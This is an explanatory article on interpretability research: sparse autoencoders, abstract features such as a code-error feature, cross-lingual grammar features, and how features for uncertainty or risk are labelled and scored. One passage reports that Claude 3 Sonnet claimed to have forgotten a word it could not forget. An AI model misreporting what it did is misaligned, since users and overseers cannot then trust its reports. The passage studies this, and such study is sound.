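# Abstract and metacognitive features in large language models: uncertainty, hedging and "things that could go wrong"

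## What a feature is, and what it would mean for one to be abstract or metacognitive

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Training adjusts the network until its predictions are good, but nobody assigns a meaning to any particular number, so interpretability researchers try to work out afterwards what the numbers represent. In recent years they have learned to split activations into thousands or millions of components, which they call features. Many features correspond to something a person would recognise, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or an expression of doubt.

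Features that seem to concern doubt, error or the risk of failure are especially interesting because they might carry information about the model itself. If developers could read a model's own uncertainty from such a feature, they could catch an unreliable answer before a user acts on it. A feature that only responds to words such as "perhaps" would be much less useful for this, but in a list of example texts it can look like one that tracks the model's uncertainty.

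### Concepts as directions

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At every token position, the model keeps one vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones.

A vector of D numbers marks a point in a D-dimensional space, and the linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions in that space. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, an activation vector is a weighted sum:

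$$x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + \dots$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $a_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. Only the sum has to be linear, and the network's computation of each $a_i$ from the text can be arbitrarily complicated. The familiar evidence for this linear structure comes from word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a point close to "queen".

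In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak form, that some are. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can represent, and this is evidence against the strong form. Hardly any finding could refute the weak form. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that features are directions is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset.

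How a feature is defined can greatly affect how well a probe detects it. One example is a small network that researchers trained on records of Othello games. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the network's activations, could tell black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the same kind of probe was trained to tell "my" discs from "yours". A search for "uncertainty" could fail in the same way if the model uses different categories from the person searching.

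### Superposition

A model needs to represent many more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, and the superposition hypothesis explains how they fit. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but it has room for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions if few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when all five were often present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

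Features that share dimensions interfere with each other, so when one is present, its neighbours also appear faintly present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to do by hand. Two features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive $h$ means that the first is present, and a negative $h$ means that the second is. If both are present, they cancel and $h = 0$, just as when neither is present. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, this rule accounts for about 99% of the variance in each. The best linear readout accounts for 50%, however rare the features are. So a low score from a linear probe does not show that a concept is missing from the activations.

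### The sparse autoencoder

If both hypotheses are roughly right, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. Their encoder computes the strength of each feature i from the activation vector x:

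$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either inactive or has a positive strength. The decoder then adds up the feature directions, each multiplied by its strength:

$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training minimises the average of a loss with two parts:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{dec}_i \rVert$$

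The left-hand term is the error of the rebuilt vector. The right-hand term adds a penalty for each active feature in proportion to its strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose, for example, that a residual stream has two dimensions and the dictionary has three features: "a date" with direction (1, 0), "doubt" with direction (0, 1) and "computer code" with direction (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions with a bias of −0.1 for each feature, and the decoder bias is zero. The activation to rebuild is (3.1, 2.1). The encoder gives 3.1 − 0.1 = 3 for "a date" and 2.1 − 0.1 = 2 for "doubt". For "computer code" it gets −3.64, which ReLU turns into 0. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (3, 2). The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 5λ.

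Adding "computer code" at strength 1 moves the activation to (2.5, 1.3). Because of interference, the encoder returns 0 for code and underestimates the other two features at 2.4 and 1.2.

Dictionaries used in practice are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three on the middle layer, ranging from about 1 million to about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, may include information not captured by the dictionary. The training loss also does not measure meaning. People or language models label each feature after training, mostly by looking at the texts on which it is active.

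### What makes a feature abstract

Labeling a feature "uncertainty" implies a prediction about how it will behave on texts nobody has looked at yet. To count as abstract, a feature should be active across different instances of the concept, stay inactive when only the surface cues are present (the words, phrases or style that often accompany the concept), and remain active when the text is paraphrased. Programming mistakes are a good test because two bugs can have no words in common, and the next section uses a code error feature as an example.

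Two measures put numbers on this. Specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{concept} \mid \text{feature active}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{feature active} \mid \text{concept})$$

Specificity is what statisticians call precision, and it is easier to estimate than recall because the researcher can start from texts that activate the feature. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the proposed interpretations well, and weak ones less well. The researchers chose these four features because they were straightforward, so the result is little evidence of how specific a feature for doubt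 would be.

Measuring sensitivity requires an unbiased supply of texts that contain the concept, and Templeton and colleagues reported difficulty doing this at scale. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model fifteen texts that activated a feature, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of those also activated the feature. In a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 1,347 features had scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human raters judged 79% of a sample of the new texts that did not activate the feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for texts that did, so bad new texts do not explain the failures.

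Tian and colleagues found this modest share of six per cent after excluding 79% of the features in that dictionary because they were rare or stopped activating on shortened examples. They note that this exclusion may favour simple features, so abstract features would probably do worse.

Surface cues are especially likely to mislead in contrastive selection, where a researcher compares two sets of texts and keeps the features whose activation differs most. If the sets are answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, and the reasoning answers often contain "therefore", a feature for that word alone would separate the sets very well. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) makes this argument and recommends treating every feature found this way as a hypothesis, then testing it by paraphrasing the texts that activate the feature most. The paper acknowledges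 that a feature might respond to both a cue and reasoning, or that information about reasoning might be spread across many features.

Passing a paraphrase test is not enough by itself. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes features for personality traits, selected using 500 pairs of texts per trait and checked again after a language model reworded all the pairs. Every feature still met the selection thresholds, but the feature for openness was active on 208 (42%) of the reworded texts that showed the trait and on 113 of those that did not, so its sensitivity and specificity were both poor.

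A failed paraphrase test can also mislead. Some dictionaries keep only a fixed number of the strongest features at each step, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) lists features that drop out of this set when someone rewords the sentence. One of them slipped from 128th place to 134th on a paraphrase of a sentence about ad blockers. That small drop put it past the cut-off, though the model's activations may hardly have changed.

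### Steering and suppression

A feature can track a concept perfectly and have no effect on what the model does. To find out, researchers change its strength while the model runs. Setting feature i to a chosen strength c means replacing the activation vector x with

$$x' = x + \left(c - f_i(x)\right) W^{dec}_i$$

Setting c above its normal value is called steering, and setting it to 0 is called suppression. In the toy example, suppressing "doubt" changes (3.1, 2.1) to (3.1, 0.1) and leaves "a date" unchanged. Templeton and colleagues steered a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its highest observed strength, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

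Steering a feature shows what it can cause, sometimes at strengths that never occur in ordinary use. Suppressing it shows whether the model was relying on it, though a null result is hard to interpret because other features may carry the same information. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest requires that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations. A causal claim requires that an intervention change behaviour "through the claimed pathway", and the pathway is the harder part to show. If a model hedges more after someone steers a feature, its behaviour has changed, but not necessarily through anything like doubt.

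### What makes a feature metacognitive

Psychologists use "metacognition" for the monitoring and control of one's own cognition. The standard model comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), who divided cognitive processes into an object level and a meta-level. *Metacognition* (Fleur, Bredeweg and van den Bos, 2021) describes the object level as including processes such as recognising objects and making decisions. Monitoring is the flow of information about these processes up to the meta-level, and control is the flow of regulation back down. In a typical experiment on monitoring, someone decides which of two boxes contains more dots and then rates their confidence in the choice. Someone who writes a reminder because they do not trust their memory is exercising control.

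Research on language models uses the word "metacognition" loosely. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, find no agreed definition, and much of the literature applies the term to any model that reflects on its output and revises it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, define metacognition as the capacity to monitor and evaluate one's own knowledge and performance. This definition doesn't require control, so an internal confidence signal could qualify even if nothing acted on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is stricter and examines, for each finding, what exactly the model monitors, how we know, and whether the model uses the result to control what it does next.

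The stricter criterion is better for features, because a probe can extract a lot of information from activations that the model may never use. So a metacognitive feature is one that carries information about the model's own processing and that other processing uses to regulate what the model does. This definition is functional and takes no position on awareness. The philosophical tests of representation are discussed with the arguments for and against calling such features cognitive.

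### Four readings of an uncertainty feature

Suppose someone asks a model when a bridge opened, and a feature labelled "uncertainty" is active while the model answers "It may have been 1912". The label fits at least four different things.

On the topic reading, the feature tracks what the text is about, in this case a doubtful date. It should also be active when the model processes a historian's account of a disputed date, even if the model knows the correct date. Templeton and colleagues make a similar distinction for deception, warning that knowing about lies is different from lying.

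Under the wording reading, the feature responds to how the text is phrased. It should be active on "may have been", regardless of who wrote it or why, and inactive on "It was 1912", even when the date is a wild guess. In the crudest version, it would also be active on "You may leave the room", where "may" expresses permission.

If the state reading is right, the feature tracks a condition of the model itself. Suppose the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.4, and 1911 and 1913 a probability of 0.3 each. The output entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, is about 1.57 bits. With 0.98 on 1912 and 0.01 on each neighbour, it would be about 0.16 bits. The feature should be stronger in the first case, whatever words the model uses next.

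Under the monitoring reading, other processing also uses the feature as information about that state, for instance to choose a hedge, decline to answer or look up the date. The feature would be metacognitive only under this reading.

All four readings predict an active feature in the unmodified example, so finding one doesn't show which reading is correct. A researcher can distinguish them by varying the model's knowledge and its wording separately. Putting the date in the prompt or leaving it out changes what the model knows, and writing the opening words of the answer for the model changes the wording.

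| Situation | Topic | Wording | State | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lacks the date; answer opens "It may have been" | active | active | active | active |
| Model lacks the date; answer opens "It was" | inactive | inactive | active | active |
| Date is in the prompt; answer opens "It may have been" | active | active | inactive | inactive |
| Date is in the prompt; a passage reports an old dispute about it in flat sentences | active | inactive | inactive | inactive |
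| Researcher suppresses the feature while the model lacks the date | less talk of doubt | fewer hedging words | spread over the years changes, or nothing does | less hedging, checking and declining; spread over the years stays the same |

We judge each case in the following sections by which of these readings its experiments can tell apart. Many experiments cover only one or two rows.

Strengthening either a wording feature or a monitoring feature makes the model write "may" more often, so this effect of steering can't show which kind a feature is. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at behaviour that involves no hedging words, such as whether the model consults a source before it answers. A single feature may also represent both the phrase and the uncertainty, because people who write "may have been" are often unsure, and a network trained on their text could well learn one direction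 for the two.

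## Features that respond across domains: code errors and grammar

The best-known example of an abstract feature is one that responds to errors in computer code, described by Templeton and colleagues in May 2024. A preprint edition of their paper followed in May 2026, but the experiments are from 2024 and concern Claude 3 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. Researchers have also used the Jacobian lens, which has its own section below, to study how Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises bugs. The 2024 tests are still worth describing in order, because each rules out a simple explanation of what the feature responds to.

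Templeton and colleagues looked for abstract features in code because claims about code can be exact. People may disagree about whether a paragraph is sarcastic, but they can check whether a program defines a variable. The code error feature is labeled 1M/1013764 because it is number 1,013,764 in the smallest of their three dictionaries.

### What activates the code error feature

The tests began with a short Python session:

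```
>>> def add(left, right):
...     return left + rihgt
...
>>> add(1, 2)
```

The function receives a value called `right` but then tries to use `rihgt`, which does not exist, so running it produces an error. Once the misspelled name appeared, the feature was active almost continuously. On this evidence alone, the feature could be responding to Python sessions, typing errors or the letters "rihgt".

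Templeton and colleagues then wrote the same bug in C and in Scheme. Unlike Python, C wraps the function in braces and declares the type of each number, and Scheme puts the plus sign first, as in `(+ left rihgt)`. The feature was active in both, which rules out Python syntax as the trigger. Features for elements of Python code carried over to related languages such as Java but not to distant ones such as Haskell, and the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found of a code feature that spanned many languages.

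All three programs contained the same misspelling, so the researchers also tested it in English prose, using a request for help with walking directions that included "turn rihgt". The feature stayed inactive, so it isn't a general detector of typing errors or of that string of letters. The result is also evidence against the feature tracking the model's surprise at an improbable token, which would be a state of the model, because "rihgt" should be improbable in prose too.

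The feature responds to more than misspelled names in code. It was also active on `1 / 0` and on `repeat("hello", -1)`, a call to a function that prints a message a given number of times. Python raises no error on the second call, because it runs a loop of −1 repetitions zero times and prints nothing. So the feature is not limited to code that crashes, although the model may have wrongly predicted a crash.

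Finally, the researchers read texts that activated the feature, drawn from a large dataset. They found programs that overflowed an array, added a string to a number, wrote to a null pointer or asserted that 1 equals 2. Some of the strongest examples contain surface cues, such as the names `thisFunctionCrashes` and `notAValidPythonModule`. These examples are poor evidence that the feature responds to the fault itself, although it also activates on `1 / 0`, which contains no such name.

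Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents "a broad variety of errors in code". They did not establish that it covers every kind of error, and they suspected that many other features represent different kinds.

### How much of the concept it covers

Templeton and colleagues defined the four scores of their specificity scale as follows:

| Score | Relation between the proposed concept and the text |
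|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout the passage |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the activating words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the activating words, or related to the text near them |
| 3 | Cleanly identifies the activating words |

The researchers applied the scale to the four simple features and to random samples, in which features scored higher than individual neurons. One of the simple features, for transport infrastructure, was also weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for certain machine parts, the sort of partial match the middle scores are meant for. The published evidence that the code error feature is specific is the handful of tests above, which the researchers chose themselves.

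Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has an unbiased sample of all bugs. Templeton and colleagues add that a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests, and that this problem gets worse as features become more abstract. The only check they report is for an easier concept, the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of the several languages they tested.

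Later work gives some reason to expect the code error feature to miss some errors. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger, in seven variants of sparse autoencoder. They also describe a known cause of low sensitivity, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive because a narrower one such as "algebra" is active instead. If a dictionary had a separate feature for division by zero, the general code error feature might not activate on `1 / 0`, even though what the model itself represents would be unchanged.

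### Steering the code error feature

To test whether the feature also affects the model's behavior, Templeton and colleagues steered it at every token position. They measured the steering strength in multiples of the feature's highest activation on the dictionary's training data.

The experiment started with a correct version of the `add` function. Normally the model continues the session with the answer, 3. With the feature set to 3 times its maximum, the model instead wrote an error message to the effect that Python's plus sign does not work on two integers. This is false, and Python never produces such a message. But the message fits the code in the prompt, which adds two integers, so the feature seems to have pushed the model towards an error while other processing supplied the details. The result shows that the feature influences the model's output.

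Given the buggy function, the model normally predicts the correct error, which is that the name `rihgt` is not defined. When the feature was steered to −5 times its maximum, the model instead predicted 3, the result the function would have given without the misspelling. If negative steering had simply damaged the model's processing of the code, the model would have been unlikely to give the correct sum.

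Both runs also fit a narrower description, in which the feature represents "an error message comes next". In another run, Templeton and colleagues added Python's `>>>` prompt to the end of the text, so that the model would next write a line of code instead of a result. With the feature at −5, the model rewrote the function with `right` spelled correctly, then called it and got 3. So the feature can affect code as well as error messages. The researchers called this result delicate because it depended on the details of the prompt. It is also a little puzzling, because a model that no longer represented any bug would have no obvious reason to rewrite the function.

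None of these strengths occurs in ordinary use. The encoder never returns a negative value, so setting a feature to −5 times its maximum goes beyond suppressing it and adds a large vector in the opposite direction. Templeton and colleagues say that interesting results usually required values outside the observed range. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, when several related ones would normally be active together.

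They also compared features with a simpler method, a steering vector computed from one or two examples of text with the concept and one or two without it. For code errors and four of the other six concepts they tried, the feature changed the output usefully and the simple vector did not. They adjusted the strengths by hand and thought simpler methods might do just as well with more examples.

### Addition and inner conflict

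Another feature, 1M/697189, is active on the names of functions that add numbers. If a program defines `bar` as a function that adds, the feature is active when the name `bar` appears later, but not if `bar` multiplies. It is also active when `bar` calls another function, `foo`, that adds. This is the reverse of a paraphrase test because the word stays the same and only its meaning changes, so a surface cue could not produce the result. Templeton and colleagues then set the feature to 5 times its maximum while the model worked out the product of 1 and 2. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

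Features outside code can be similarly abstract. Feature 1M/284095 is active on passages about people torn between options, such as a character "in a terrible quandary". The researchers looked for nearby features by comparing directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features for balancing trade-offs were close to those for opposing principles and legal conflict, while features for emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt were further away. Anthropic's summary of the work also lists relationship breakups, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22" as neighbours.

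These topics share hardly any vocabulary, so the arrangement seems to follow meaning. This is weaker evidence than the code tests, though, because the neighbourhood did not separate into clean clusters, and because it shows that several features have similar directions, not that a single feature is active on both a divorce and a lawsuit.

The inner-conflict feature also appeared in an experiment that looks closer to metacognition. The researchers told the model a word and asked it to forget it. The model claimed to have done so, although a transformer cannot forget text that is still in its context. The feature was active just before this answer. When the researchers set the feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget information.

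If the feature responds to dilemmas as a topic, that is enough to explain what happened, without assuming that the model was torn between obeying and telling the truth. The text presents an assistant in a dilemma because it faces an impossible request, and the feature might be just as active if the assistant were a character in a novel. Steering a different feature, for openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer, so the change in behaviour doesn't point to conflict in particular.

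### Grammar across languages

The code error feature is a single case chosen by the people who found it. Grammar allows a more systematic test of whether features cross domains, because linguists have already labeled the same concepts in many languages. English usually makes a noun plural with "-s", as in "scientists", and Turkish uses "-ler" or "-lar", as in "hemşireler" (nurses). A feature active on both would have to track plurality, since the endings have nothing in common.

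Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B was trained on text that was more than 90% English, while Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages. They used sentences in those 23 languages from a collection that marks each word for properties such as number, gender and tense.

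For every pair of a concept and a language, the researchers trained a probe on activations from layer 16, in the middle of the model. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, using mostly English text. To find out which features each probe relied on, they used attribution patching, a method that estimates how much the probe's score m would change if one feature took the value it has on a contrasting sentence:

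$$\text{estimated effect} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{contrast}} - a_{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here a is the feature's strength, and the derivative is how fast the score changes with a. If the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of strength, and the strength drops from 4 to 0 on the contrasting sentence, the estimated effect is −2. Because the derivative can vary between those two values, the researchers calculated it at ten points between them.

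They kept the 32 most influential features for each concept in each language and compared the lists across languages. The overlap, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either, reached 50% for some concepts, or about 21 shared features out of 32. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The mostly English Llama model had about as much overlap as Aya.

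Brinkmann and colleagues then removed the multilingual features, counting a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages, a lenient threshold. This reduced the average performance of the Llama probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. So the probes relied mostly on a small set of features that many languages share.

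This result is about the probes, however, and some features that strongly affected a probe had no similar effect on generated text, so the researchers tested generation separately. While the model translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish, they set a single hand-picked feature, such as one for the past tense, to a high value. This often changed the targeted property of the translation (tense, number or gender) and rarely changed the other two. It failed for some concepts, and the right value varied with the concept and the language.

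Some features are also shared between concepts. On average, two different grammatical values shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, but masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6%. Words like French "il" are both masculine and singular, so training on them does little to separate the two concepts.

### A bug in the text and a mistake of the model's own

Of the four readings, these results support the topic reading, provided that "topic" includes properties not named in the text, such as a fault in a program or the number of a noun. The wording reading fails for the code error and addition features, because the researchers varied the words and the meaning separately. Nothing here supports the state or monitoring reading, because the bugs were in text that someone else had written, and no experiment varied what the model knew or how well it was doing. A feature's breadth is not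 evidence that the model is monitoring itself, since even a feature for grammatical gender can be shared across fifteen languages.

Testing the state reading would require a feature that tracks mistakes the model is about to make. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for one in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model short Python problems and recorded its features at the last token before it began to write. They then used contrastive selection to find the feature that best separated the problems the model failed from those it solved.

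On new problems the feature caught 98.5% of the failures, and 70.3% of its warnings were right. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.821, and Tahimic and Cheng call the prediction reliable. But their percentages fit a test set of 272 failures and 116 successes, with the feature giving a warning on 381 of the 388 problems. A rule that gave a warning on every problem would score 0.824. On a measure that does not depend on the warning threshold, the feature scored about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. So it predicts the model's mistakes weakly at best, despite its high F1 score.

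## A feature labelled "things that could go wrong"

A label such as "things that could go wrong" is harder to test than "code error". Passages about danger tend to contain words like "risk" and "warning", and a feature that responds only to those words could easily receive the same label.

### Public features for risk

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the features of open models, lists several features with labels of this kind. One of them, number 529 in a dictionary for layer 24 of Gemma 2 9B, has labels from three language models. GPT-4o mini wrote "references to various types of risks and potential harm", which describes a concept. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "'risk' or 'risks'" and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote "risk of", which both describe a word.

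The site also lists the tokens that each feature promotes, or makes more likely to come next. These come from multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for every possible token. The ten tokens that feature 529 promotes most are all forms of "risk". This supports the narrower labels, although a feature for danger in general might also promote "risk".

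A feature that Neuronpedia labels "risks or negative outcomes" looks broader. It promotes "risk", "harm", "jeopardize" and "lose", as well as 万一, a Chinese expression for "in the unlikely event that". It is active on about one token in 200. Another, labelled "phrases that discuss the worst-case scenarios and predictions", mostly promotes "worst", "worse" and "scenario", but its Neuronpedia entry also includes "peor", Spanish for "worse". When a feature promotes words for the same idea in two languages, that is some evidence that it isn't specific to one English word.

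For other features, the promoted tokens don't help to interpret the feature. In layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B, Neuronpedia has a feature labelled "phrases indicating potential negative consequences or issues" that promotes `BeginContext` and the German word for audio files. The label could still be right, because a feature can also influence the output indirectly, through later layers. But neither a label nor a list of promoted tokens is enough to tell whether a feature represents a concept or just the words commonly used to express it. None of these features is documented well enough to serve as a worked example, so the crossed test below uses a hypothetical feature.

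### How a feature gets its label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual labelling procedure. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to describe some 300,000 individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Researchers have since applied the same procedure to sparse autoencoder features.

1. **Collect examples.** The researchers run the model on a large amount of text and keep the passages where the feature is most active. For the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, Neuronpedia used about 3 million tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) kept the 40 strongest examples of each feature, with 32 tokens of surrounding context.
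2. **Write a description.** They mark the tokens that activate the feature and ask a language model, the explainer, what the examples have in common. The prompt in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows ten passages and asks for one or two sentences, or in one condition for at most ten words.
3. **Score it.** A language model, the scorer, tries to predict from the description where the feature will be active.

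In 2024 the research group EleutherAI found that descriptions written only from the examples that activated a feature most strongly were too narrow to fit its weaker activations. Using examples from the whole range of strengths gave better descriptions. Telling the explainer which tokens the feature promotes made little difference to the scores.

Some early labels concern doubt or imperfection. GPT-3.5 labelled one feature in a dictionary for GPT-2 small "words related to certainty or confidence in statements", but Neuronpedia lists "there", "someday" and "glad" as the tokens the feature promotes most. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) described a feature for "things (especially humans) being flawed", one of 16 million found in GPT-4.

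OpenAI published five excerpts that activate the GPT-4 feature. In one, a parent tells a toddler that everyone has bad days. In another, a programmer says that every real system "has warts", and a third is about corruption in churches. These excerpts share few words, which suggests that the feature responds to a concept. But in another excerpt, the writer praises an image for its perfection, with "not the slightest blurring", so the feature may respond to talk of perfection as much as to flaws. OpenAI said at the time that it had no good way to check such interpretations.

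### What the scores measure

Bills and colleagues scored their descriptions by simulation. The scorer reads the description and a text and guesses the strength of the neuron or feature at each token t. The score is the correlation between the true strengths f and the guesses g:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)(g_t-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (f_t-\bar f)^2\,\sum_t (g_t-\bar g)^2}}$$

Suppose a feature has strengths 0, 0, 2 and 6 on the four words of "The ladder could slip", and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 3 and 5. The correlation between the actual and predicted strengths is about 0.96.

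Detection scoring is simpler because the scorer only decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage. EleutherAI used 50 passages that activated the feature, five from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 20 random passages that did not. In fuzzing, every passage activates the feature and has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the right tokens are marked. EleutherAI placed the marks correctly in 50 passages and incorrectly in 20.

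These two methods are much cheaper than simulation. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) attributes this roughly 150-fold saving to detection scoring and open-source models. Scoring can still cost more than writing the labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports costs of $5 for the descriptions of 540 features and $45 for the scores.

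Simulation and detection usually use random passages as examples of text where the feature is inactive. Hardly any random passage mentions a hazard or contains the word "hazard", so the labels "hazards" and "words such as hazard" would get almost the same score. EleutherAI recognised this problem and tried using passages that activate similar features instead, but the method did not yet account for features that are often active together.

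Fuzzing has a different weakness, because a high score on some tests does not require a good label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined the fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia stores for GPT-2 features. A rule that ignored the label and only checked whether the middle token was marked did better than the language models that had produced the scores. The language models may not have relied on this shortcut, since they rarely made the same mistake in the few cases where the rule was wrong (16 for each scorer).

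EleutherAI also tried generation scoring, in which a language model writes new passages to fit the label and the score is the number of passages that activate the feature. For a significant fraction of labels, none of the passages did. A good score on any of these tests does not show that the model learned the concept in training, because features of untrained models can also receive plausible labels.

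### How often labels are wrong

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the highest-scoring GPT-2 XL labels. They sampled 300 neurons from the 0.6% whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed twenty words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for other text that activated each neuron.

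On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the labels. These figures are the sensitivity and specificity defined earlier, respectively. Huang and colleagues call them precision and recall because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron is active. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and one labelled "four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003.

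They also explain how such labels could score so well. Each simulation score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The scorer can find the mistake only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a proportion p of passages does, the chance is

$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

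With p at one in a thousand, the test misses the mistake 99.5% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons had the effects their labels implied by swapping activations between prompts. For example, the model reads "The year after 2023 is", but they set one neuron to the value it had when the prompt mentioned 2000. If that neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity matched the concept on the test inputs had much more effect, so the labels had missed information that was in the network.

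The superposition hypothesis predicts that single neurons will respond to several unrelated things, and that features should do this less. The sensitivity test by Tian and colleagues supports this to some extent, since only about 6% of the features with high interpretability scores were active on half or fewer of the new texts. But the scores correlated only weakly with sensitivity (0.24). Tian and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to errors in the scores, because many features with high sensitivity and low scores looked interpretable when they read the examples.

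They had also tried adding labels to the prompts that generated the new texts, but this made the texts less likely to activate the features. They believed that the labels were sometimes too general. EleutherAI found labels too narrow, but the two findings are compatible. An explainer that reads ten warnings about machinery might write "risks". That label is too general for a feature that responds only to machinery, and too narrow for one that also responds, more weakly, to any bad news.

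The decline in sensitivity with larger dictionaries is fairly small. For Gemma 2 2B, the average fell from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

Some labelling failures are visible only when someone compares two features. In *DECODE* (2026), a person checking labels found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". Another feature was active only on "state". Each label was accurate for its own examples, but neither mentioned that the first feature excluded "state".

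### Coffee and coffins

The best-documented public feature with a label about hazards appears in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026). Ronge and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to try to repeat the main results of Templeton and colleagues. They used published dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The language model o4-mini had written the feature labels.

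Some features behaved as expected from their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers steered it upwards, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

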